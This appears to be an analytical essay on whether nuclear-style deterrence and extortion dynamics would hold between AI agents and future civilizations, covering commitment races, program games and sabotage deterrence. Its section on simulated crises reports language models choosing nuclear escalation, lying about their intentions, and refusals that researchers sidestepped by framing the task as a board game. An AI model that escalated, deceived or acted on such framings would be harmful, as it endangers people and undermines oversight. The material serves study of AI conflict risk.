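| Nuclear rivals | Threatener's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | 10 | −10 |
| Target refuses, threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |
| Target refuses, threatener attacks, target retaliates | −1,000 | −1,000 |

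If the target refuses, the threatener gets 0 by backing down and −1,000 by attacking, so it backs down. The target can foresee this, so it refuses.

Suppose Alice demands resources worth 10 from Bob. If she mistreated the animals, she would lose 1, and by Bob's values the loss would be 100.

| One-sided threat | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bob gives in | 10 | −10 |
| Bob refuses, Alice backs down | 0 | 0 |
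| Bob refuses, Alice carries out the threat | −1 | −100 |

Backward induction gives the same outcome in this game. If Bob refuses, Alice will back down because she prefers 0 to −1, so Bob refuses. *Threats without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 1996) reaches the same result in a more general model. A threatener who cannot commit to carrying out her threat, and who would lose anything by doing so, extracts nothing.

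But Alice needs a far smaller stake to commit to her threat. Schelling treated a commitment as a penalty that a party imposes on itself for backing down, which works only if the penalty is greater than what the party would lose by going ahead. Alice can bind herself by staking anything worth more than 1, such as a small deposit that she forfeits if she relents, or a reputation worth 2. The nuclear threatener would have to stake more than 1,000, and few governments have anything that matters more to them than their own survival.

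If both threateners have made it impossible to back down, the nuclear threat is worth making only when the target is more than 99% likely to give in, because it takes a hundred successes to offset one failure. Alice's threat is worth making when Bob is more than 9% likely to give in. She could make eleven such threats, carry out ten of them and still break even, while her targets lost a total of 1,010. The prospect of mutual ruin discourages all but the safest threats, and Alice's payoffs leave little of that discouragement.

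A threat can work without this imbalance. As Schelling pointed out, a driver might succeed by threatening to smash another driver's old car with his own new one, if the other driver believed him. Alice would lose little by carrying out her threat, which makes her easier to believe and more likely to go through with it.

### When each side can harm what the other values

Bob's position would be stronger if he could do the same to Alice. Suppose he can spend 1 to destroy ancient monuments that she values at 100 and he values at nothing.

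| Two-sided threat | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bob gives in | 10 | −10 |
| Bob refuses, Alice backs down | 0 | 0 |
| Alice carries out the threat, Bob does nothing | −1 | −100 |
| Alice carries out the threat, Bob retaliates | −101 | −101 |

Once Alice has harmed the animals, retaliating would take Bob from −100 to −101, so he does nothing. Alice can foresee this too, so she is back in the one-sided game. Bob's ability to retaliate doesn't restore deterrence if he has no reason to use it.

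Bob can commit himself to retaliating as easily as Alice can commit herself to her threat, though, and even an uncertain prospect of retaliation helps him. If Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that he will retaliate, her average loss from carrying out the threat rises from 1 to 11, and the threat is worth making only if he is more than 52% likely to give in. If she is sure he will retaliate, he must be more than 91% likely to give in. So when both sides are vulnerable, much of the restraint that the nuclear rivals had can return, and a fairly small chance of retaliation is enough for most of the improvement.

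It also gives Bob the means to threaten Alice. A nuclear war would leave both sides with little to fight with, but Alice and Bob would have spent only 1 each and could do it again. After ten rounds, each would have lost 1,010, slightly more than in the nuclear war.

Bob's values may prevent him from retaliating in kind. If Alice cared about her people's happiness instead of monuments, he would have to make people suffer to hurt her, and he may think their suffering is as bad as the animals'. He would then lose about 101 instead of 1 by retaliating, and Alice would have good reason to doubt that he would.

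Alice may also have very little that anyone can spoil. If she wants only a comfortable life on one well-defended planet, Bob can hardly harm her, but she also has little use for what she could extort from him. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that many moral views could get nearly everything they want from a small fraction of all resources. A party that wants as many galaxies as it can get, and doesn't care what happens in the others, is more worrying. It could keep adding to the suffering that Bob abhors, while he could only deprive it of resources, since he could not create anything it abhors.

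### What makes a good hostage

Schelling compared nuclear deterrence to an exchange of hostages, including in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960). The comparison helps explain when vulnerability is mutual, because hostages sometimes fail to deter.

Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he doesn't secretly dislike her. He imagined sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia, with each new class arriving before the last one left. He saw no chance that the United States would attack Russia then, but he was less sure that the Russians would be sure of it. He doubted even more that the Soviet government could convince Americans that fear for its own children would restrain it.

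The economist David Friedman gives a medieval example in *The Hostage Problem*. King Stephen of England took John Marshal's second son, William, hostage to guarantee that John would keep an agreement. According to Friedman, John used the time to prepare for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and could make more. Stephen had overestimated how much John cared about his son, and he was too kind to carry out the threat anyway.

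Each superpower had prepared to destroy the other's cities, and neither could plausibly have claimed that it didn't mind losing its own. Between groups with very different values, it may be much less clear what the other side cares about. Bob also starts at a disadvantage because he cares about animals that belong to Alice, while she has no such concern for anything of his. Although he never gave her a hostage, she has one wherever she can obtain an animal.

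Parties sometimes make themselves vulnerable on purpose. Schelling noted that companies benefit from the right to be sued, because nobody would lend to a borrower that could break its word without being sued. Alice might likewise place something she values within Bob's reach to get a deal he would otherwise refuse. She would have no reason to do so if she expected to get more by threatening him.

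A proposal for controlling AI would create such hostages. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Under its Plan A, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's if the other broke the deal. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the rival country.

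Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that either country would carry out its threat to destroy the other's data centres if the other cheated on the agreement. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent rapid rebuilding, and by then these might make up most of the physical economy. China might prefer to join the race. Fear of retaliation, which stops nuclear powers from attacking, could therefore stop China from enforcing the agreement.

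This is mildly encouraging for the precedent, because mutual hostages make it less likely that anyone will carry out a threat, though they also make threats less useful for enforcing a deal. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. This would make punishment more certain but bring back the danger of carrying out a threat by mistake.

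### Harm in instalments

A threatener can make a large threat more believable by dividing it into small ones. If the target ignores the first, the threatener can carry it out with little harm to itself, which gives the target more reason to believe the rest. In one of Schelling's examples, a donor cuts aid slightly after each misuse of funds, because nobody would believe a threat to end it altogether. In another, a landlord shuts off the utilities instead of evicting the tenants. He thought a similar tactic had made French troops leave a province in northern Italy in June 1945, after they had announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act.

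Alice could divide her threat into a hundred parts, each costing her 0.01 and Bob 1. Suppose Bob at first thinks there is a 5% chance that she will carry out the whole threat. He expects to lose about 5 by refusing, so he won't pay the 10 she demands. After she has carried out five parts, he might put the chance of her finishing at 50%. He now expects to lose 47.5 more by refusing, so he pays. Alice has spent 0.05 to gain 10, and Bob has lost 15.

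Alice carried out 5% of this threat, though most people would say that it succeeded. A thousand such threats would do as much harm as fifty carried out in full. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about the total harm, so it is not enough to show that nobody would ever carry out the largest threats.

The risk of a general war makes it hard for nuclear powers to carry out threats of mass destruction against each other. The nearest case is the bombing of Hiroshima and then Nagasaki, and Japan surrendered within a week of the second attack. These remain the only nuclear attacks in history, and they were made on a country that had no nuclear weapons and no other way to do comparable harm to American cities.

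### The bargain that both would prefer

Carrying out a threat is wasteful even when the threatener loses little by it. According to a research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation on conflict between advanced AI systems, threateners bear the direct cost of doing harm and sometimes risk retaliation or legal action. In the one-sided game, Alice and Bob would both be better off if she backed down, or if he paid her 3 and she left the animals alone.

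The same agenda describes two countries that could settle a dispute over territory with a simulated war. Suppose the territory is worth 10, one country has a 70% chance of winning, and each would lose 2 by fighting. A real war then has an average payoff of 5 for the stronger country and 1 for the weaker. If both trust the same simulator and let one run decide who gets the territory, the average payoffs rise to 7 and 3.

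Clifton explains in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that even rational parties can fail to reach such a bargain, because they hide information, cannot make binding promises or have already made conflicting commitments. If Alice has bound herself to accept nothing less than 10 and Bob has bound himself to pay nothing, she will harm the animals even though both regret it. Nuclear rivals would each lose 1,000 by failing to agree, so both have a strong reason to keep looking for a settlement. Alice has much less reason to do so because she would lose only 1.

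A little spite would remove even that reason. If Alice gained 0.02 for every unit Bob lost, she would gain 2 from the harm and lose 1. In the nuclear game, the threatener would want war only if it valued each unit of its rival's loss more than a unit of its own. Clifton thinks it unlikely that any party would lose nothing from conflict, but warns that training could make AI systems spiteful if it rewarded them for doing better than their opponents, since hurting an opponent would then improve their score.

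Even with a spiteful Alice, a better bargain exists, because Bob would pay much more than 1 to protect the animals. But Alice would struggle to convince him that she'll leave them alone after he has paid. Shavell and Spier found that if both sides know which payment will be the last, the threatener does the harm and the victim pays nothing. Nothing would stop Alice from harming the animals after the last payment, so Bob won't make it. As in the chain-store game, the same reasoning then rules out every earlier payment.

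If no payment is known to be the last, Bob can keep Alice from carrying out her threat by paying a little at a time. If she would gain 1 by carrying it out and values each year's payment 5% less than the previous year's, slightly more than 0.05 a year is enough. This assumes that she can carry out the threat only once, an assumption that *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) states openly. If she could do the harm every year, Bob would have to pay about twenty times as much, and her threat could then stand for ever without being carried out only because he kept paying.

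*A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) shows that an aggressor who can take steps that merely risk a war can extract payments even when war would hurt both sides. It also finds that a steady stream of payments appeases an aggressor better than a lump sum.

Another proposal is to make threats harmless in the cases where they are carried out. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that treats threats against something unimportant as seriously as threats against what its owner really values. For example, Bob's agent might respond to Alice's threat to simulate clouds exactly as it would to a threat to mistreat animals. Alice could then extort just as much with this threat, and no animals would suffer if bargaining failed. But she would have no reason to prefer the harmless threat unless the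 agent gave in to it slightly more readily, and she would also have to believe that the agent really cared about clouds.

### Retaliation by ordinary means

Instead of answering Alice in kind, Bob could seize her territory, sabotage her industry or stop trading with her, and his values may allow all of these. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a similar form of deterrence for present-day states, which they expect to threaten sabotage against any rival project that seeks sole control of advanced AI.

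The best argument for applying the nuclear precedent to groups with different values is that almost any goal requires resources, so even a party that abhors nothing can lose a great deal. If harming the animals started a war or a boycott that reduced Alice's payoff by another 999, her total loss would be 1,000, and her payoffs would be the same as the nuclear threatener's. Exclusion from trade could also be an enormous punishment, if the gains from trade are as large as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect.

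Bob must be strong enough to retaliate, though, and willing to accept the losses that retaliation would bring him. He might fight a war to prevent a loss of 100, but he is unlikely to fight one over an instalment of 1. Schelling compared nuclear destruction for a small offence to prison for overtime parking, a punishment so excessive that people might not believe the threat.

Cutting trade is a better response to small offences, because Bob can also do it in small steps. Alice loses only 0.01 with each instalment, so if she also lost trade worth 0.5 every time, her tactic would be worthwhile only if Bob was very likely to give in. If she traded mostly with others, they would have to cut trade too. Those who don't care about animals would be giving up profitable trade for Bob's sake, although Alice might next threaten something they do care about.

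## Commitment and information between AI agents

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states go to war when there is nearly always a bargain that both would prefer. He gave three explanations: states may hide what they know about their own strength, they may be unable to commit to a settlement, or they may want something they cannot divide. Advanced AI could make each of these obstacles smaller or larger.

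### Why rational rivals fight

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, sets out the standard bargaining model of war. Two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share *d* of the pot and the winner takes the rest. Side A wins with probability *p*, so war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. If *p* is 50% and war destroys 20% of the pot, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, and both would prefer any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6.

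The range of acceptable bargains is always as wide as *d*, the share of the pot that war would destroy. Almost any division is better than fighting if war would destroy 99% of the pot, but there is very little room for agreement if it would destroy 1%.

Private information can eliminate every bargain that both sides would prefer to war. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, war would destroy 20% of it, and each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war, and no division gives both that much. They can't easily correct the mistake by talking, because each gains by exaggerating its strength. But if war would destroy more than half of the prize, a bargain exists even when both sides are certain of victory, since their expectations add up to less than 1. Nuclear rivals therefore did not have to agree about who would win, though they could still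 misjudge how much risk the other would accept.

The inability to commit can cause war even when both sides know everything. Suppose A and B will divide a pot worth 1 this year and another next year. A would win a war 30% of the time this year and 90% of the time next year. The winner of a war this year would take both pots, but the war would destroy 20% of each, so B expects 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12 from attacking now. If B waits, A can offer it as little as 0.08 next year, because B could then expect only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 from fighting. Even if A gave up the whole of this year's pot, B would end up with only 1.08, so B attacks because A can't commit to giving it more next year.

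A would be willing to promise more. If A could bind itself to leave B 0.2 next year and gave up this year's pot, B would get 1.2 by keeping the peace and A would get 0.8, compared with the 0.48 A expects from war.

Indivisible stakes are probably the least important of Fearon's causes. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, points out that two countries that can't divide a territory can still divide the chance of getting it, as they did in the simulated war described earlier. But the loser still has to accept the result, so the problem partly becomes one of commitment.

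### What AI could reveal or hide

A government can't let a rival inspect its generals' minds to confirm that they are telling the truth, but something close to that might be possible with AI systems. Two rivals could inspect each other's war-planning systems. Or they could jointly train a new system to examine both sides' secrets and report only which side would probably win. Neither side would gain much by bluffing if the other could check its claims.

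Goldstein expects AIs and humans to have trouble agreeing on who would win a war between them. Scores on AI tests do not show how likely an AI is to win, and there have been no wars between AIs and humans to learn from. Developers cannot fully explain how their systems reach decisions, and the systems sometimes behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions. AIs and humans might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People who think of AI as a tool might not see it as something to bargain with, and might put their chance of victory at 100%. Two AI systems with similar designs should find it easier to agree, so his argument is weaker for them.

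The need for good information depends on how destructive the conflict would be. Another part of Clifton's agenda, published by the Effective Altruism Foundation, describes a model by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay in which each side knows its own strength but not its rival's. They found that a settlement can reliably prevent war only if war would be destructive enough, because the settlement must satisfy each side even if that side is as strong as its rival thinks it might be. Rivals whose wars would be less destructive would therefore need much better inspection than nuclear powers did.

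Inspection would also help an extortionist. Alice could learn which harm Bob would give up the most to prevent and exactly how much he would give up. Bob could learn whether she was bluffing, but that would not protect him if she wasn't.

AI could make shifts in power more dangerous too. Goldstein notes that AI systems sometimes gain abilities suddenly as developers train them with more data and computing power, and that systems able to improve themselves might advance even faster. Fearon found that rational parties may be able to keep bargaining through a gradual shift, but a sudden one gives the declining side a stronger reason to attack early. Some bargains would also shift power. If humans and an AI system disagreed about whether it should be allowed to improve itself, a compromise that allowed even a little improvement would strengthen its position in the next dispute. Goldstein suggests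 capping increases in AI capabilities, but a cap would also require an enforceable agreement.

### Programs that can read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how readable source code could make promises binding. He used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. In Clifton's version, both get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, so both defect and get −2.

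Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's code before acting. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get −1. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets −2 at best, so neither has a reason to change, and they can cooperate without a court or a future relationship.

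In the earlier example, A could use such a program to guarantee B its 0.2 next year. Two states could go further and hand their weapons to an AI system that both had inspected and that would punish whichever side broke the agreement. They would not have to trust it completely, as long as they expected a better outcome from it than from fighting or from waiting while a rival pulled ahead. Such an enforcer could remove the main reason rational parties fail to make peace.

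A jointly trained system to enforce a deal between AI agents might not be easy to build. One side could hide a flaw in it, and the other could not reliably predict its behaviour by reading its internal numbers. In the Effective Altruism Foundation's example of two robots that each press a button, reading a robot's program proves little unless something also guarantees that the robot will press the button the program selects. The terms would also reflect each side's power when they made the deal, so the stronger side could lock in very unfair ones. As with disarmament, an enforcer that took away both sides' weapons would keep the peace by ending the threats.

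The same technology would make extortion believable. Alice could publish a program that mistreats animals unless Bob's program pays her 10. With the payoffs used earlier, Bob loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, so he pays. Previously he could refuse because Alice preferred to back down, but her program no longer lets her. This works only if Alice commits first. If Bob had already published a program that never pays, Alice would lose 1 by carrying out her threat and gain nothing, so she would leave him alone.

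### Two programs playing Chicken

Alice and Bob both want to commit first, which makes their contest a game of Chicken. Each program can either commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives way, or stay flexible. The table shows one program's payoffs, taken from Clifton, and the game is symmetric.

| This program's choice | Other stays flexible | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 0 | −1 |
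| Commit | 1 | −10 |

If one program sees that the other has already committed, it gives way, because a payoff of −1 is better than −10, and neither program carries out a threat. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, both carry out their threats.

When the programs choose without seeing each other, the game has an equilibrium in which each commits 10% of the time, so both commit in 1% of games. Committing is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 on average, and staying flexible is also worth −0.1, so neither program can do better by changing.

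More generally, if each program would lose *L* in a collision, each commits with probability 1/*L*, and they collide with probability 1/*L*². They collide in one game in a million if the loss is 1,000, and in one game in four if it is 2. In this model, programs rarely commit when a collision would ruin both, but they collide often when it would do little damage to either. Each program's average loss from collisions is also higher with the smaller threat, at 0.5 per game compared with 0.001.

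Letting the programs read each other's code does not necessarily solve the problem. A program that gives way when it finds a commitment will lose to any program that commits without reading the other's code. If both try to predict each other before deciding, each has to predict the other's prediction of it, and the calculation may never end.

### The race to commit

Clifton credits Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, with the idea of a *commitment race*, in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other does. In the usual story about the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window to force the other to swerve. This works only if the other driver sees it happen and can still steer.

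Suppose each side commits at a random moment within a hundred days, and news of a commitment takes one day to reach the other. The chance that both commit before either hears of the other's commitment is about 2%. It rises to 19% if the fear of being second makes them commit within ten days, and to 75% if they commit within two. Haste also makes the commitments worse, because each side has less time to learn what the other wants or will accept.

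Clifton thinks transparency could help or harm. A country that watches its rival closely might discover a doomsday machine while the rival is still building it. But transparency also increases the incentive to commit, because a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

One proposal is for a program to threaten harm only if the other side refuses a particular division, rather than demanding that it give up everything. In the game above, an even split would be worth 0 to each side, which is better than the −0.1 they expect from taking their chances. The Effective Altruism Foundation acknowledges that this is fragile. If one program insists on 60% because it has a different standard of fairness, and the other won't accept less than 50%, both carry out their threats over a difference of 10%. They could commit to a more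 flexible procedure, such as taking turns to make offers, but their procedures would have to be compatible.

### Why nuclear rivals could back down

Kennedy and Khrushchev could still back down from their threats. Moscow twice demanded that Western forces leave Berlin, then let the matter drop both times. Such threats were often vague enough that a leader could retreat without admitting it, and subordinates had time to object. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine captain Valentin Savitsky had already called for the nuclear torpedo when Vasily Arkhipov, another officer aboard, talked him out of it. A program committed to responding to an attack would have had no one to intervene unless its designers had provided for it.

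A program's designers could write exceptions into it. The program might suspend its threat if the evidence of an attack was weak, or if the other side had made its own commitment without knowing about this one. But every exception gives an opponent something to fake. If Alice's program spared Bob whenever he proved that he had committed before he heard from her, he would have a reason to forge the date. Fewer exceptions make the threat more reliable but leave the program less able to correct a mistake.

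Nuclear rivals also had an obvious place to stop. Goldstein takes from Schelling the idea that enemies limit a war by recognising the same lines, such as a coast or the difference between conventional and nuclear weapons. In his example, two sides get 0.4 each from a limited war and 0.1 each from a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so, and a line that both can see makes that easier to believe. An AI system may have no cities, civilians or territory that an enemy could spare in return for the AI sparing the enemy's. Two AI systems might share other lines, but they would have had less time to learn them.

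Nuclear governments found it hard to make their threats fully credible, and that difficulty may have helped prevent nuclear war. The peace since 1945 is therefore weak evidence about parties that can easily bind themselves to carry out their threats.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have put current language models in charge of imaginary nuclear powers. These models can't make binding commitments of the kind described above, but the experiments test whether the models are as cautious as human leaders usually were.

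In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other or themselves. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could lie about their intentions, and the game sometimes replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

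| Share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

No model made even a small concession, and after a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent lowered its level of force only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Accidents caused both of its all-out wars, though it had already chosen very extreme moves.

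Credible signals did not reliably prevent nuclear use. Two copies of Claude mostly treated each other's signals as credible, but were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also treated each other as credible, and played for forty turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These were single games in different scenarios, so the contrast is only suggestive.

The rules of Payne's game probably encouraged escalation. Territory moved towards whichever side chose the more forceful action, and a side that gained enough of it won. A human president who fires a nuclear weapon to gain territory also has to think about what happens to the country afterwards. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game with freely written moves and no assigned goals, and the models avoided war. When League and Dawson told one side to settle a border dispute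 on its own terms, the dispute became a nuclear war. They ran each version only a few times, so they can't say which difference from Payne's game mattered.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the models' reluctance to de-escalate comes from their training texts. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use their weapons. They also warn that games between models are evidence about models, not about human crises.

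A much larger study found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions about what a state should do. In crises between states, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but an actual attack in less than 2%. Each question was multiple choice and stood alone, so no opponent could respond and no crisis could escalate. The study also had no human answers for comparison.

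Jensen and colleagues asked the models every question five times. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A rival with a copy of such a model could run it many times to estimate the odds of each answer, but still not know what it would do in a real crisis. Agents that read each other's code would then learn less than the theory of program games assumes.

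*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) removed the fear of retaliation by having nine models advise a nuclear power whose opponent had no nuclear weapons. In the game, launching always won. Four of the models launched in at least 83% of runs in every scenario and language. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. The instructions did not mention casualties and said that the leadership expected to win. Touchent also presented the task as a board game, because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes.

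Newer models have replaced those Payne tested, and none of these studies measures how a future civilisation would behave. Their results still make it unsafe to assume that AI agents would inherit human restraint. Since Nagasaki, the United States has not used nuclear weapons even against opponents that had none, while most of Touchent's models launched when the game rewarded it.

### Threatening to sabotage superintelligence

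In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) try to adapt nuclear deterrence to AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost every mental task. They call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM) and think it already exists because data centres are hard to protect.

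*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of responses that runs from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and missile strikes. It recommends that states keep the standoff stable by explaining this ladder to each other, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. AI systems could carry out some inspections and report only whether a site was breaking the rules, so that no human inspector learned its secrets.

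The threat of sabotage is only loosely comparable to MAD. Sabotage comes before the feared event and might stop it, whereas nuclear retaliation comes after the attack it was meant to prevent, when it can do little good. A government therefore has an ordinary reason to go through with sabotage, which makes the threat easier to believe and also more likely to be carried out.

A government would first have to know what its rival was doing. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has secretly begun a forbidden project, and that spies would report the project 80% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it didn't. A report would then have only about a 30% chance of being true, so if a government attacked after every such report, about 70% of its attacks would be against rivals that had no forbidden project. If inspections cut the rate of false reports from 10% to 1%, the chance that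 a report was true would rise to 81%.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is a single event, whereas AI improves gradually. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States could keep enlarging its projects in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. David Abecassis, another critic, worries that AI research could speed up so much that rivals have only days or weeks to respond. Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat may not deter at all, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged.

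Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. They propose a red line at AI research that runs without human involvement, and they expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Even a state that kept going would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would slow it down.

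The reply about speed depends on a forecast that nobody can check yet. The cyberattack example is weak because rivals may not have wanted to destroy the American power grid in peacetime, whereas several governments and companies do want superintelligence. Much of the nuclear record is weak for the same reason.

Delaney splits the argument into three steps, with China making the threat. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these personal estimates gives about a 25% chance that the threat succeeds. Even then, China would have carried out part of its threat by sabotaging American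 AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja want deterrence to last for some years, until states can agree on a more stable arrangement. They suggest that early acts of sabotage could show a rival what other states will not tolerate. Nuclear powers, by contrast, have never launched a small nuclear attack on each other to show what would provoke a larger one.

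## Distance, number of parties and length of time

A missile can fly from Russia to the United States in about half an hour, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no state has used one in war for 81 years. Advanced civilizations might be millions of light years apart, number in the thousands and last for millions of years. Distance could make them safer than nuclear powers, but larger numbers and longer times make it much more likely that at least one threat will be carried out.

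### War between two galaxies

In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge worked out how a war might go between two civilizations that each control a galaxy and use the energy of all its stars. He assumed that nothing can travel faster than light. In his example, a civilization in Andromeda attacks one in the Milky Way from 2.5 million light years away.

The fastest weapon would be a laser powered by many stars. It would give no warning, because the first light to reach the target would be the attack. Rob Wiblin, who presented Millidge's analysis in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, puts the laser's power at 10^35 watts and the energy needed to blow Earth apart at about 10^32 joules. At that power, destroying Earth would take about a thousandth of a second, not the few microseconds Wiblin gives.

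However, the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could still hit stars and planets, because they move predictably enough, but a habitat that changes course at random could be almost anywhere by then.

A projectile launched at close to the speed of light can steer towards its target as it approaches. But light from the launch arrives first, which gives a defender who sees it time to prepare. Over a distance of about 2.5 million light-years, the defender has about 280,000 years if the projectile flies at 90% of the speed of light, and 25,000 years at 99%. A small push from a laser is enough to make the projectile miss, so the defender doesn't have to destroy it, and space is so empty that it will probably never hit anything else.

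Invasion ships are the weakest option. They have to slow down on arrival, which would make them visible for thousands of years, and they would then face the defender's entire industry with no supplies from home.

Millidge expects a cautious civilization to spread into billions of moving habitats, with spare factories and weapons in obscure orbits. An attacker could not find them all in a first strike, so the survivors could bombard it for millions of years. That would give both sides first-strike stability, and an attacker would usually use more resources in the war than it could gain.

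He allows two exceptions. An attacker that hates its rival might fight even if it would lose more than it gained, and a young civilization that still clusters around its stars could lose nearly everything in a surprise attack. The second exception gives older civilizations a reason to attack early, just as a declining state has a reason to attack a rival it expects to outgrow it.

### How much the distance helps

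Suppose a habitat changes its speed by one metre per second, a slow walking pace, right after the attacker last sees it. The attacker fires 1,000 shots a second, each destroying everything within 300 kilometres of its aim point. The table shows how long the attacker would need to cover every place the habitat might have drifted to.

| Distance between rivals | Age of the aim when the beam arrives | Possible drift | Time to cover the area |
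|---|---|---|---|
| 5 light years | 10 years | 320,000 km | 18 minutes |
| 100 light years | 200 years | 6.3 million km | 5 days |
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 160 billion km | 9 million years |

These figures ignore gravity, and a real habitat could move faster. If it moved at 100 metres per second, an attacker five light years away would need about four months to cover the area instead of 18 minutes. But the time grows with the square of the distance, so most of the protection is lost between neighbouring stars, where Millidge thinks defence keeps only a small advantage. His reassurance therefore applies best to rivals in separate galaxies, while rivals that share a galaxy are more like the nuclear powers.

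### Objections from physics

An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, finds several mistakes in Millidge's reasoning. The most important concerns the laser, whose light spreads as it travels, and spreads more when the source is narrow. Millidge imagines sources thousands of kilometres across, but according to the critique, an attacker would need one at least 100 billion kilometres wide.

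Millidge's source is far too narrow, but the critique overstates the width needed a thousandfold. By the critique's own formula, the radius of the spot is 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of the source. For infrared light with a wavelength of a millionth of a metre, a 300-kilometre spot in the next galaxy requires a source about 10^11 metres wide, or two thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. A ring of lasers around a single star could be wide enough, if its builders could keep all the lasers in phase.

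The critique also argues that deflecting a projectile is harder than Millidge suggests. Pushing a billion-kilogram projectile 100 kilometres off course, starting one light-hour from the target, would take about 10^20 joules. But at 90% of the speed of light the projectile carries about 10^26 joules, so the attacker would need a million times as much energy as the defender. The defender would need sensors and lasers far out in space, since an observer at the target would see the projectile at that distance less than seven minutes before impact.

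Some of the other corrections help the attacker. Invasion ships could brake with magnetic sails instead of carrying fuel, though the sails would be visible too. Sheltering behind a black hole, as Millidge suggested, may not work because the black hole's gravity bends light around it and can focus that light on the region behind. Scattered habitats give off as much total heat as crowded ones, so an attacker could still tell roughly where a civilization lived.

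The critique concludes that defence probably does have the advantage between galaxies. Its more serious objection is that Millidge assumes two equal rivals. A civilization that controlled a thousand galaxies could commit far more resources than a defender with one.

### Safe borders and what happens behind them

Defence against conquest does not stop a group from creating things that others abhor inside its own territory. If Alice controls a well-defended galaxy, she can mistreat animals there and Bob can do little about it. The distances that protect him from her armies also keep him from seizing her territory, which would have been one of his best responses to her threat.

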